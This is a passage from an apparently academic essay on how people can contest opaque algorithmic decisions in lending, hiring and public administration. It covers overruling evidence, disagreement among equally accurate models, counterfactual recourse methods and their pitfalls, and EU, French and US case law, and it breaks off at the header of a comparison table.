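A model uses a fixed list of features, which may leave out the most important fact about a person. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence if considering it would reverse the decision. In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and the student produces early drafts, handwritten notes and a version history of the essay. Aisha's overruling evidence might be a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month.

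The justification offered for reversing decisions on this ground is a theorem that decision makers who use additional evidence will, on average, make no more normatively wrong decisions than before. The proof doesn't work for a bank that requires at least an 80% chance of repayment, because it counts approving someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid as equally bad, which only suits a threshold of 50%. Suppose 100 applicants each seem to have an 82% chance of repaying. The bank approves them all and makes 18 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 50 people with a 90% chance and 50 with a 74% chance. The bank now approves the first group, of whom 5 default, and refuses the second, of whom 37 would have repaid, for a total of 42 mistakes.

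The theorem still holds if the mistakes are weighted by their cost to the bank. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense if one bad loan costs the bank as much as four missed good ones. With those weights, using the evidence lowers the bank's cost from 72 to 57. But the people in the second group are not better off, and more of them can now legitimately complain that they would have repaid.

Another problem is that the theorem assumes the bank sees the additional evidence about everybody, whereas applicants who appeal will send only what helps them. A sensible reviewer would give that evidence less weight. And the bank usually has no model that can score a job contract, so, as Freiesleben and colleagues admit, the roles reverse and Aisha has to explain why the contract makes her a good enough risk, and the two sides negotiate. She can do this knowing only that the model did not take the contract into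 account.

A person cannot always show that a wrong refusal is wrong. For example, someone with terrible finances who is about to win the lottery would repay a loan, but has no evidence of this.

### When equally good models disagree

The remaining ground, predictive multiplicity, can apply even when the file is accurate and complete. Some of the many choices made in training a model rest on knowledge of the subject, but others, such as the random numbers that start the process, are arbitrary. Different choices would have produced models that were about as accurate overall but disagreed about particular people.

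Suppose the bank trains 50 such models and runs Aisha's application through all of them. Eighteen approve her and 32 refuse. Given her features, either approval or refusal is the correct decision. If approval is correct, 32 of the 50 models are wrong about her, a share of 0.64. If refusal is correct, 18 are wrong, a share of 0.36. Either way, at least 36% of the models are wrong about her, and one can know this without knowing which decision is correct. If the bank's own model is in effect a random draw from the same pool, it had at least an estimated 0.36 chance of getting her wrong. In general, the estimated lower bound is

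θ̂ = min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse).

With 50 models this is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.07, and it tends to come out slightly too low.

The bound holds only if the bank has no good reason to prefer its own model to the others. Whoever trains the 50 models must also choose them at random and without regard to Aisha's features, since otherwise either side could pick models that suited it. Her data must also be correct, because if all 50 models scored wrong data, we can learn little about her from how they split. The wrong-data theorem depends on nearly the opposite assumption, that the data were wrong and the model was right. Aisha could still argue both as alternatives, as lawyers often do, but she could not combine them into one proof.

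The figure of 0.36 is a bound on the chance that a randomly drawn model gets Aisha wrong, before anybody knows which way that model decides. It is not the chance that her refusal was wrong. The refusal is wrong only if approval was correct, and the split among the models, most of which agree with the refusal, doesn't settle that. The bound would also have been 0.36 if the bank had approved her. It can't exceed 0.5, and it is zero if all 50 models refuse her, even if they all learned the same mistake from the same historical records.

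So disagreement among the models is better evidence of arbitrariness than of error, since it shows that Aisha's result depended on choices that have no bearing on whether she would repay. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this makes a decision indefensible, but the bank can reasonably answer that every rule has borderline cases and that it applied the same model to everyone. This answer is stronger if the 50 estimates all lie between 0.78 and 0.82 than if they range from 0.50 to 0.95, because in the second case the bank knows almost nothing about her. Even then, the obvious remedy is to find out more, since approving everybody on whom the models disagree would amount to lowering the threshold. Disagreement among the models therefore seems a good reason to review a decision, but a poor reason by itself to overturn it.

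Aisha also can't produce this evidence on her own. She would need the bank's training data to build the 50 models, or a rule requiring the bank to build them and report the result.

### Testing the model with altered inputs

Besides helping people correct errors, what-if access would let them look for signs that a decision broke a rule. Huang and Grote sort wrong decisions by how well counterfactuals expose them. Counterfactuals work best for discrimination, as with Kenji, the applicant who would have got the job if he were white. The earlier problem of telling which of two conflicting decisions is wrong matters much less here, because the dependence on race is itself wrong.

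Counterfactuals are less helpful when a generally sound pattern doesn't fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, who is vegan. The model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a good argument if he knows about diet, iron, anaemia and his own condition, and connects them. Counterfactuals are least helpful for finding errors in the data, which are quicker to find by checking the record.

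Even for discrimination, one counterfactual is seldom enough. A candidate who was refused an interview might still have been refused if she were white, or if she were a man, even though a white man with her record would have got one. One would have to test 15 combinations of changes to rule out discrimination across four characteristics, and 63 for six. Many models also have no field for race, but could still discriminate through something correlated with it, such as a postcode.

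Huang and Grote therefore want affected people to choose the tests themselves and to have several attempts. They would limit the number of attempts because repeated queries can let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. People may not know what to test, so Huang and Grote suggest case workers who would know the model and previous disputes and could ask the right questions, as a doctor does with a patient who can't think of any cause for a headache. They accept that this would be expensive and that the added knowledge would help some applicants manipulate the system.

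Stewart has worked out a similar scheme in more detail. Anyone who received an adverse decision could request access within 30 days and submit up to 50 altered copies of their application to the version of the model that made the decision. If the organisation had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the applicant. In an invented example, hiring software scores a 58-year-old engineer named Maria at 0.42, below a threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. When she replaces the names of older technologies with newer ones, it rises to 0.69. Either result would entitle her to an appeal, at which the employer would have to justify the difference.

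The graduation-year result is stronger evidence than the skills result. An employer would struggle to defend the effect of the graduation year, but might reasonably care whether an engineer knows current technology, and Maria can't claim the newer skills unless she has them. Stewart leaves such questions to whoever hears the appeal. A company could also program its system to behave better during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions. To address this, Stewart proposes unannounced inspections and logs that show whether the system treats test queries differently.

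### Checking a decision against stated rules

If an organisation has committed itself to rules, a challenger can compare the decision with those rules without examining the model. Aler Tubella and colleagues proposed the compliance contract for this purpose. The organisation's lawyers and developers list the laws that apply, translate vague requirements into ones a computer can check, such as the 30% limit in the Lufthansa example, and seek the regulator's approval of the result. The organisation must also record the inputs, the relevant circumstances and the software version at the time of each decision. It could check every decision, but Aler Tubella and colleagues expect most organisations to save money by checking only contested ones.

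Dignum and colleagues turn the check into a structured argument between the organisation and the affected person. The organisation first asserts that its decision is right, and the person only has to deny this to make it give a reason. For example, it might say that she is too old for a youth loan because she is over 18. She can answer that unemployed people qualify until they are 25, and the organisation can then produce an identity card that gives her age as 26. The first side without a sufficiently strong reply loses.

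This puts useful pressure on an organisation that can't explain its model, because the model's output alone is a weak ground for a decision. But the outcome depends on which grounds the rules allow. If the bank's only stated rule is to lend to people who score above 0.80, it will win every time. The method protects people only to the extent that someone other than the bank, such as a legislature or regulator, helps set the rules.

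### What happened in 168 legal cases

Stewart also studied how real challenges turned out, using 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which an algorithm played a material part in a decision about employment, housing, credit, health care, benefits, criminal justice or online platforms. Many of the decisions involved people as well as software. Of the 120 resolved cases, challengers who had obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109, or 93%. Challengers without such evidence won 1 of 11, or 9%. That one win concerned unemployment benefits in California, where public outcry forced a reversal. Six of the eight losses with evidence were claims against online platforms, which a US law known as Section 230 largely shields from liability for what users post.

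The cases most relevant to opaque decisions are those with partial access, where challengers had outputs or could infer patterns but lacked the inputs or the logic. Challengers won 56 of these 58 cases. Patterns in outputs also decided one case that Stewart codes as full access. The US employment discrimination agency obtained a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup because outcomes across many applicants showed that its software filtered out older people. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no other evidence, and all four lost.

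Stewart says the study can't show that access causes success. Lawyers decline cases they can't prove, challengers drop cases when the evidence turns out to be weak, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim already looks strong. One person coded all the cases and checked 50 of them again two weeks later, with 94% agreement on access. In borderline cases, the coding rules come close to defining access as having a good case, because Stewart recorded partial access if the challenger could make specific, testable claims about the system and no access if the claims stayed general.

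Stewart's discussion also treats three failed cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as having evidence, but the published list codes them as having none. By the list's coding, 1 of 14 cases without evidence succeeded. The list also includes audits and cancelled programmes, in which no individual got a decision reversed. These problems would not eliminate a gap of more than 80 percentage points, but selection might account for much of it. It is safer to read the study as showing that people have won many cases without knowing how a system worked, but very few without any evidence of what it did.

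### Facts, forecasts and rankings

Cheating and repayment are very different for someone challenging a decision, although Freiesleben and colleagues treat both as things the decision maker would like to know but can't observe. Drafts and notes can come close to proving whether a student cheated, because that is a fact about the past. The bank could only forecast whether Aisha would repay, and since it never made the loan, later events can't settle the question either.

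Without an explanation, a person's chances depend heavily on this difference. Many decisions about benefits depend on present facts, such as age, income, residence or the number of children at home. Someone who has the documents and knows the rule can prove that she qualifies, whatever the software did. Sheppard's dispute was of this kind, since the question was whether the debt was hers.

When a decision rests on a forecast, a person can prove that the inputs were wrong or incomplete, but the conclusion is still an estimate, and a reviewer who sees all the evidence may reasonably still refuse. Suppose a bank refuses loans to everyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. An applicant, Aisha, can refute the bank's reason by proving that her debts come to 38%. But if the bank refused her because her forecast score was 0.73, the same proof would only get her a new score, which could also lead to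 a refusal.

It is even harder to show that a decision based on a ranking is wrong. Suppose an employer interviews the top 10 of 400 applicants, and a rejected applicant proves that the software overlooked two years of her experience. Her score should go up, but whether she belonged in the top 10 depends on the other 399 files, which she can't see and which may also contain errors. Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions don't fit this case well, because they assume a fixed threshold and a yes-or-no property of one person. She could still show that the employer broke a rule, for instance by marking her down for her age. That would prove that it treated her unlawfully, but not that she would otherwise have got an interview.

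## Does advice on what to change protect the person refused?

A rejected applicant who cannot prove the decision was wrong may still want to know how to get a different answer next time. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations provide counterfactuals with automated decisions, favourable or not. They hoped these would help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one in future. Counterfactuals are weak evidence that a decision was wrong, but they could still be good advice.

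A counterfactual describes a different application, and the applicant may have no way to turn hers into it. The smallest change that flips the result might be to make her ten years younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search only among changes that a person could make:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x).

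Here x is her current features, a is a set of changes to them, f is the lender's model, and A(x) is the set of changes she could make. Somebody has to specify what A(x) contains. It might include a rise in her savings or a fall in her debts, but exclude a drop in her age or the loss of a doctorate. The advice is the solution that is easiest for her to make. If there is no solution, no change in A(x) will get her the loan while the lender keeps this model. The method covers linear models, which add up weighted features, and standard software solved each case in less than a tenth of a second.

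### A worked example

Suppose Aisha tries a smaller lender, which uses the formula

score = 2 × years in job + 0.5 × savings in thousands − 3 × missed payments

and approves anyone who scores at least 10. She has been in her job for 2 years, has $4,000 saved and has missed 1 payment, so she scores 4 + 2 − 3 = 3 and falls 7 points short. She cannot undo the missed payment, and doing so would only bring her to 6. But she could save another $14,000, or stay in her job for another 3.5 years, or combine the two, for instance with one more year and $10,000. Ustun and colleagues would have the lender list such options in the refusal letter.

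Suppose she sells her car for $14,000 and reapplies the same week, but the lender has just raised its threshold to 12. She scores 10, so the lender refuses her again. She has given up her car and still needs another $4,000 or another year in the job.

The advice was correct when she received it. Ustun and colleagues warn that a stricter threshold can also remove recourse altogether if the features a person can change have no room left to improve.

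### What a change takes in practice

Even with a fixed threshold, the advice could be wrong about what Aisha needs to do. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that features are not actions. Someone who wants a higher income can ask for a raise, work longer hours or find another job, and each of these may affect other features. If Aisha moves to a better-paid job to save faster, her years in the job go back to zero. She then loses 4 points, as many as she would gain from $8,000 of savings. A letter that mentions only savings gives her no reason to avoid this.

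The advised change can also be larger than necessary. If Aisha stays in her job and saves $4,000 a year, she gains 2 points a year for savings and 2 for time in the job. She reaches 10 points after 21 months, having saved $7,000, half the amount recommended in the letter.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, turned this criticism into a different optimisation problem. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a $25,000 raise, to $100,000, or a $5,000 increase in her balance, to $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise would be enough, because it would also lift her balance to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

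They prove that changing the features a counterfactual names will in general produce that counterfactual only if those features don't affect any others. Their remedy is to search over interventions. The algorithm changes one or more features, uses a causal model to work out the consequences, and then computes the new score. This is clearly right in principle, but somebody has to supply the causal model. If a lender wrongly assumes Aisha will save 30% of any raise, she could follow its advice and still be refused. Any lender can account for some effects without a theory of her finances, though, such as the months that pass while she saves.

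An applicant's score also may not keep rising as they follow the advice. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job and disfavours those who have stayed for five or more. An applicant who stays too long could end up worse off than before. Lenders can prevent this by training models under monotonicity constraints, which guarantee that moving a feature in the recommended direction never lowers the score.

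The way search methods measure the burden of a change is harder to fix. They usually put features on a common scale based on how much they vary among past applicants. A year in the job might count the same as $5,000 of annual income on one lender's data and $10,000 on another's. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and neither scale reflects how burdensome the changes would be for her. If she is about to leave her job for one with better health insurance, for example, advice to stay is bad however small the change looks.

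A lender could tailor its advice to each applicant, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) is a recent example of research on such personalised recourse. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because the bank would need to know about Aisha's health, family and plans to give advice that respects her circumstances. She would have to give up privacy to gain autonomy. People tell lawyers such private details, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have a duty to act in their clients' interest.

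It would be better to let applicants choose from a varied list of options or use a tool for trying out changes. Aisha could then take her plans into account without telling the bank about them. Barocas and colleagues object that enough options would reveal the model, but a limit on queries, like the one proposed for what-if access, would reduce that risk.

### Who picks the advice

Lenders can pick the advice that suits them, just as they can pick explanations. Huang and Grote, following Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, call this "explanation hacking". Interest rates offer a simple opportunity for it. Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower whose letter tells her how to qualify for an expensive loan. She may never learn that a different change would have qualified her for a cheap one, and the lender may have picked the rate that earns it the most.

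Advice on what to change can mislead people even when the decision maker means well, because a search for the easiest changes tends to leave out features that nobody can change. Barocas and colleagues worry that an applicant could conclude that her choices decided the outcome when it depended largely on her race. A varied list of feasible options doesn't solve this, since race would not be on it. She would need separate information about the features that counted against her, including those she couldn't change.

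*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest lender could give one group easier changes to make and hide this from an auditor. Many search methods start from the person's application and improve it in small steps until no further step helps, so the result can depend heavily on the starting point. The researchers trained models on loan and crime data for which the usual methods found changes of similar difficulty for two groups, so an auditor comparing the groups would find no problem. After a slight alteration to the favoured group's data, the same methods found changes for that group that were up to 20 times easier. The manipulation did not make the models less accurate.

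Slack and colleagues found that the search became more robust when they added noise to its starting point, limited the features it could use, or simplified the model. An exhaustive search like Ustun and colleagues' should not have this weakness, since it finds the smallest change wherever it starts. An exhaustive search may take too long for complicated models, so an auditor using a quicker method should at least repeat it from several starting points.

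### Models that change before the person comes back

The raised threshold was an invented example, but lenders do routinely retrain their models. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier findings that advice often stops working when a lender refits its model to newer data or to data from another region, and sometimes even when it retrains the model on the same data.

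One technical response is to look for changes that would lead to approval under a range of possible future models. In Aisha's case, the lender could have anticipated a threshold of 12 and advised her to save $18,000 instead of $14,000. This would have protected her, but she would have had to save an extra $4,000 to guard against the lender's decisions. If the threshold had stayed at 10, she would not have needed the extra savings.

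Wachter and colleagues suggest a legal response, also discussed by Barocas and colleagues, in which the law would treat a counterfactual as a promise. A lender would have to approve anyone who made the recommended changes, even if its model had changed in the meantime. The lender would object that it may have to lend to people it now considers bad risks, for example after a recession starts. It could reasonably ask for an expiry date, and for an exception if something else about the applicant had got worse. Even with those limits, a promise seems better than robust advice, because it puts the risk of a model change on the lender, which decides when to change the model. But it could discourage lenders from giving specific advice unless the law required them to.

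### Advice that defeats itself

A person can sometimes raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. König and colleagues call this gaming, and contrast it with improvement, which changes the real outcome. In their example, a company uses a model to choose whom to interview for a software engineering job. The model has learned that good candidates often have either a master's degree in the subject or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The company could advise rejected applicants to work on either. Studying for the degree would teach them to program, but they could fake the GitHub activity with a tool that posts something every day.

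If only a few people follow the advice to increase their GitHub activity, they get their interviews. If many do, GitHub activity stops being a sign of skill. The company refits its model, the new model gives the activity less weight or none, and the people who followed the advice fail when they reapply.

König and colleagues compare three ways to generate advice. Ordinary counterfactuals look for the cheapest change that flips the model's decision. Causal recourse, the method of Karimi and colleagues, looks for the cheapest action that will probably flip it once the side effects have played out. Improvement-focused recourse looks for the cheapest action that will probably make the person qualified. In symbols, for an action a and a target probability t, causal recourse requires

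P(accepted | x, do(a)) ≥ t,

whereas improvement-focused recourse requires

P(qualified | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

The researchers tested the methods in several simulations, including one built from real data on college students' grades. In each, they had rejected applicants follow the advice, then refitted the model on a mixture of old and new data. In the college simulation, the acceptance rate of people who had followed the advice fell by nearly 80% under both ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse. Under improvement-focused recourse, the rate didn't change in any of the simulations.

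König and colleagues deliberately made gaming easier than improvement, so that the first two methods would recommend it, and they assumed that everybody complied. Their 80% figure is therefore not a forecast. Real applicants would follow advice less reliably, which would protect those who did follow it. But gaming often is easier than improvement, and a method that minimises the applicant's effort will tend to recommend it.

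Advice to make a real improvement can also backfire. In one constructed example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the company accepts any group in which at least half are. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and advises them to get a degree. Most of them also lack the independence that the job requires, so only about 18% would be qualified even with the degree. Once these people have degrees and make up a fifth of the data, the share of degree holders who are qualified drops to about 43%. The refitted model then rejects all degree holders, including those who never needed any advice.

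The company could have avoided this by recommending the degree only to people who would probably become qualified by earning it. The improvement-focused method is designed to do this, provided that the target probability is high enough. It is the best of the three methods for both the applicant and the company, since someone who gets a loan by gaming the system may be unable to repay it. However, it requires the lender to know what causes people to repay, and most lenders have data only on what predicts repayment.

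Sometimes there are too few places for everyone who follows the advice to succeed. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) treats recourse as an allocation problem, in which many people seek a limited number of favourable decisions and the best advice for each person may not work for all of them together. If an employer interviews 10 of 400 applicants and tells the other 390 how to reach the top 10, at most 10 people can get an interview next time, however much they all improve. The problem is smaller for loans with a fixed approval threshold, unless the lender runs short of money to lend.

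### People who cannot change the result

Advice on what to change can't help some people. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that has records of 150 borrowers and knows only whether each had applied before and whether they were at least 60. The most accurate model for these data rejects everyone who is at least 60 and has applied before. Of these 42 people, 15 repaid their loans. They can't become younger or undo an earlier application, so the only remedy for those 15 is to contest the decision.

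To find such cases, Kothari and colleagues list every combination of features a person could reach, which they call the reachable set, and run each combination through the model. If every result is a refusal, the person has no recourse. The method works on any model an auditor can query, however opaque, and the auditor can reuse the reachable sets to compare models.

They applied this to three public credit datasets, training three kinds of model on each. In the FICO data, between 22.2% and 31.3% of the people refused had no way to get approved, compared with 7.1% to 28.6% in the German credit data and 0.2% to 16.5% in the third dataset. The researchers trained these models themselves, so the percentages may not match those of any real lender. The tests also included only limits that apply to everybody, such as being unable to get younger. Real applicants have further limits, so the true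 shares for these models would be higher.

A lender could leave fewer refused applicants without recourse by choosing a different model, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the FICO data, a random forest and a gradient-boosted model were about equally accurate, but the random forest left 31.3% of refused applicants without recourse and the gradient-boosted model left 22.3%.

Ordinary advice software doesn't reliably detect the problem. When Kothari and colleagues ran DiCE, a popular program, on the gradient-boosted model, it gave impossible advice to 42.1% of the people refused. This was mostly because it could not handle rules that link several features, such as the rule that a person ages while an account gets older. For another 21.1%, it found no advice although some existed. Applicants might spot an impossible suggestion at once, but about 27% of people got advice that changed five or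 more features together, which makes a contradiction easy to miss.

Listing every reachable combination becomes impractical when features such as income can take any value. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, therefore test a random sample of feasible changes. If all of them fail, the sample supports a statement about how rare successful changes are. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than a share τ of feasible changes would work, an auditor needs more than

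log(0.05) / log(1 − τ)

failed attempts. That comes to 29 attempts for a share of 10%, and 299 for a share of 1%. The 50 queries that each applicant would get under the proposal in *Beyond Explanation* could establish only that fewer than about 6% of changes work, and only if she chose them at random. Even 299 failures would not prove that she has no recourse, since one unusual combination might still succeed.

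Cheon and colleagues used this test on models they had trained to predict rearrest among 29,400 people in New York State. For 17.3% of those predicted to reoffend, the prediction would not change even if their criminal history were erased and they were enrolled in more programmes, mainly because of their age at release and a record of drug abuse. They also describe a risk score from the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission that predicted reoffending for every man under 21, whatever his record. Nobody had noticed this, although the formula was simple, many experts had examined it, and outside auditors had checked it periodically. Rudin makes a good case for readable models, but evidently people also have to check whether those models give anyone a prediction they can't change.

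Lenders are unlikely to discover these errors from their own results. As Kothari and colleagues note, a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Someone the model will always refuse never gets the chance to show it was wrong.

### Whether people follow the advice and succeed

Nearly all of this evidence comes from calculations on old or artificial data. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) calls the lack of real examples a serious problem for the field. Well-cited research relies on synthetic data or on datasets collected for other purposes, such as the German credit data. The paper's researchers knew of no public dataset from a real recourse system.

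They suggest the closest real example may be the list of reasons that American lenders must send to people they refuse. These notices are much vaguer than the advice recourse researchers have in mind. According to Barocas and colleagues, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived there too briefly or too long. The official guidance also suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. Those may well be the hardest to improve, so even good data on how people respond to the notices would reveal little about how they would respond to precise advice.

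There seems to be no published field study that gave refused people specific advice and tracked how many acted on it, reapplied and succeeded. This is surprising, because the experiment would be fairly easy to run. A lender could send advice to a random half of the people it refuses and compare the two groups' later applications, approvals and defaults. The lender would also need to record what people gave up to follow the advice, since a rise in approvals might not be worth it if they had sold their cars. Without such a study, nobody knows whether recourse advice helps most people, a few people, or mainly those who already had the money to make the changes.

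### Who should have to change

The ethical case for recourse rests on more than those numbers. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people cannot plan their lives without a dependable way to reverse bad decisions. Huang and Grote also describe an argument by Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, based on the capability approach, an ethical theory concerned with what people are able to do and be. On this view, advice is valuable because it gives people real options, so it must be feasible and varied enough to suit different lives.

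Both arguments support more than advice. Karimi and colleagues quote Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's definition of recourse, which begins "the systematic process of reversing unfavorable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies". A successful appeal would also fit that description. Advice gives a person little to plan with if it expires without warning or she can't afford to follow it.

The main ethical objection to recourse is that it puts the burden of changing on someone who may have been in the right. Huang and Grote, drawing on Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, consider it misleading to imply that the person should change when the decision was morally wrong. If a lender turns down an applicant because of her race, she should not have to compensate by saving more than a white applicant would. Advice also lets institutions steer people's financial and educational choices, which some critics regard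 as paternalistic even when the choices are sensible.

This objection is strong against offering advice in place of an appeal, but weak against offering both. Many refusals are correct by the lender's own standard, and good advice is more useful to a person who really is a bad risk than an appeal she will lose. But neither she nor the lender can easily tell whether her refusal was correct. If Aisha saves the $14,000, gets the loan and repays it, the lender will probably count her as a success for its advice, even if she would have repaid the loan had she been given it the first time.

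## Does the law allow a challenge without an explanation?

Giving Aisha advice does not oblige a lender to review its refusal, but some laws do. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

Article 22 prohibits organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person by automated means alone, unless a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to get a human to intervene, to give their point of view, and to contest the decision.

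Article 22(3) doesn't mention an explanation. A right to one appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's preamble. Courts use the preamble to interpret the articles, but it isn't legally binding by itself.

### The dispute over Article 22

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the omission was deliberate. The European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the negotiators left it in the preamble. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Wachter and colleagues took this to mean information about how a system works in general. Organisations must provide some of it when they collect a person's data, before there is any decision to explain. On this reading, people can contest a decision but have no right to know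 why it went against them.

In *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) compared contesting a decision to an appeal, which is worth little unless the decision maker has to consider its merits. They argued that a fair appeal probably also carries a qualified duty to give reasons. In *Do Algorithms Rule the World?*, Brkan (2019) went further and derived a right to explanation from Article 22 together with the information rights, since a person who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can hardly contest it.

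The law's text better supports Wachter and colleagues, while its purpose better supports their opponents. But an underwriter could meet a duty to give reasons by justifying the decision, for example by citing the bank's limit on debts, without explaining the model. Mendoza and Bygrave's argument supports a right to such a justification, and that right is compatible with an opaque system as long as somebody can defend the result.

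### What the Court of Justice decided

The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment of her credit by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked the credit agency how it had assessed her, and the agency pleaded trade secrets. (In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had already held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by buying its scores from somebody else.)

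The Court found a right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h), which gives people access to information about automated decisions. Its reasoning depended on the right to contest. The main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), and they can't do so effectively if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. The agency therefore had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the woman's data. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not follow them. If an agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

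So Wachter and colleagues were right that Article 22(3) contains no right to an explanation, but an organisation can no longer rely on that.

How much this requires of an opaque system is less clear. The words "actually applied" suggest that the explanation must be faithful to the model, so an approximation like LIME's may not be enough. However, the Court added that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual is available even for an opaque model, so the ruling probably doesn't outlaw these models. It also does little to stop a lender from disclosing whichever true counterfactual suits the lender best.

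An earlier ruling was stricter about opaque systems. EU law requires airlines to pass booking records to police units, which automatically compare them with databases and preset criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the Court upheld this scheme but narrowed it. Because the police must set the criteria in advance, they may not use machine-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. The Court also said that such technology might be too opaque for anyone to understand why a program had flagged someone. This could deprive passengers of the effective remedy in court that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees.

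The scheme already required an officer to check every match individually. In 2018 and 2019, officers found that at least five out of six people flagged had been wrongly matched. The Court still did not consider human review a sufficient answer to opacity. It held that a passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program worked, and so must the passenger unless state security prevents it.

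This reasoning may not fully apply to loans, because a refused borrower knows what the decision was about and can send in bank statements. A flagged traveller might not know what raised suspicion, and innocence is hard to document. The case for demanding intelligibility is stronger when people have less evidence of their own.

### The French rule on self-learning algorithms

By then, France had set a stricter rule for its own administration. A 2018 law allowed public bodies to make individual decisions by algorithm alone, and members of parliament challenged it before the Constitutional Council. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the law because of its safeguards. The administration must tell people that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main characteristics. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by algorithm alone.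 Anyone may appeal within the administration, which must then decide again without relying solely on the algorithm. The law also forbids the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

The scheme therefore included a working appeal, but the Council still required an explanation. The public body must control its algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it used the algorithm in her case. From this the Council concluded that an algorithm can't be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation.

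Few systems fit that description exactly. Many organisations train and test a model, then leave it unchanged until the next version, so it doesn't revise its own rules. But a frozen neural network can be just as hard to explain, and the duty to explain in detail seems to exclude it too. A public body could keep such a model by having an official make the decision, because the rule covers only decisions that an algorithm makes alone. The rule also doesn't apply to private lenders.

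### Two American cases

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process, which usually includes some chance to contest the evidence. Judges have disagreed about how this applies to secret software.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a school district used a company's secret formula to score teachers on their students' test results, and treated low scores as a ground for dismissal. A federal judge refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim. Anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and the teachers had no way to check. The district also would not promptly correct a known error, because rerunning the analysis for one teacher could change the scores of all the others. The judge compared the case to an older one in which air traffic controllers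 had lost their jobs over drug tests and the laboratory had destroyed the samples.

The judge wrote that the company could keep its secrets, but that the proper remedy would then be to overturn the policy. The district settled before trial later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) reached the opposite result. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the Wisconsin judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen his COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the scores because the company would not disclose how it weighed the factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that he could check the answers and criminal record used to produce the scores and could argue that other information pointed to a lower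 risk. It also found that the trial judge had independent reasons for the sentence. The court did require future reports to include a warning to judges about the formula's secrecy and limitations, and it barred judges from treating the scores as decisive.

Neither Loomis nor the teachers received an explanation. However, Loomis could verify his inputs, and a person with other evidence made the decision, whereas the teachers could neither recalculate their scores nor get a known mistake corrected quickly. These two cases suggest that American due process requires a way to test a decision more than an explanation of it. Loomis's ability to test his was rather limited, because he could find wrong data by checking his inputs but could not show that COMPAS misjudged people whose data were right. The Houston standard is better because a teacher with the formula and the data could find either kind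 of mistake.

### What the statutes require at each stage

Legislatures have since written more detailed rules. The table compares the main ones by what a person can get before the decision, after it, and on request.

| Law | Notice | Reasons | Access to data and correction | Human review |
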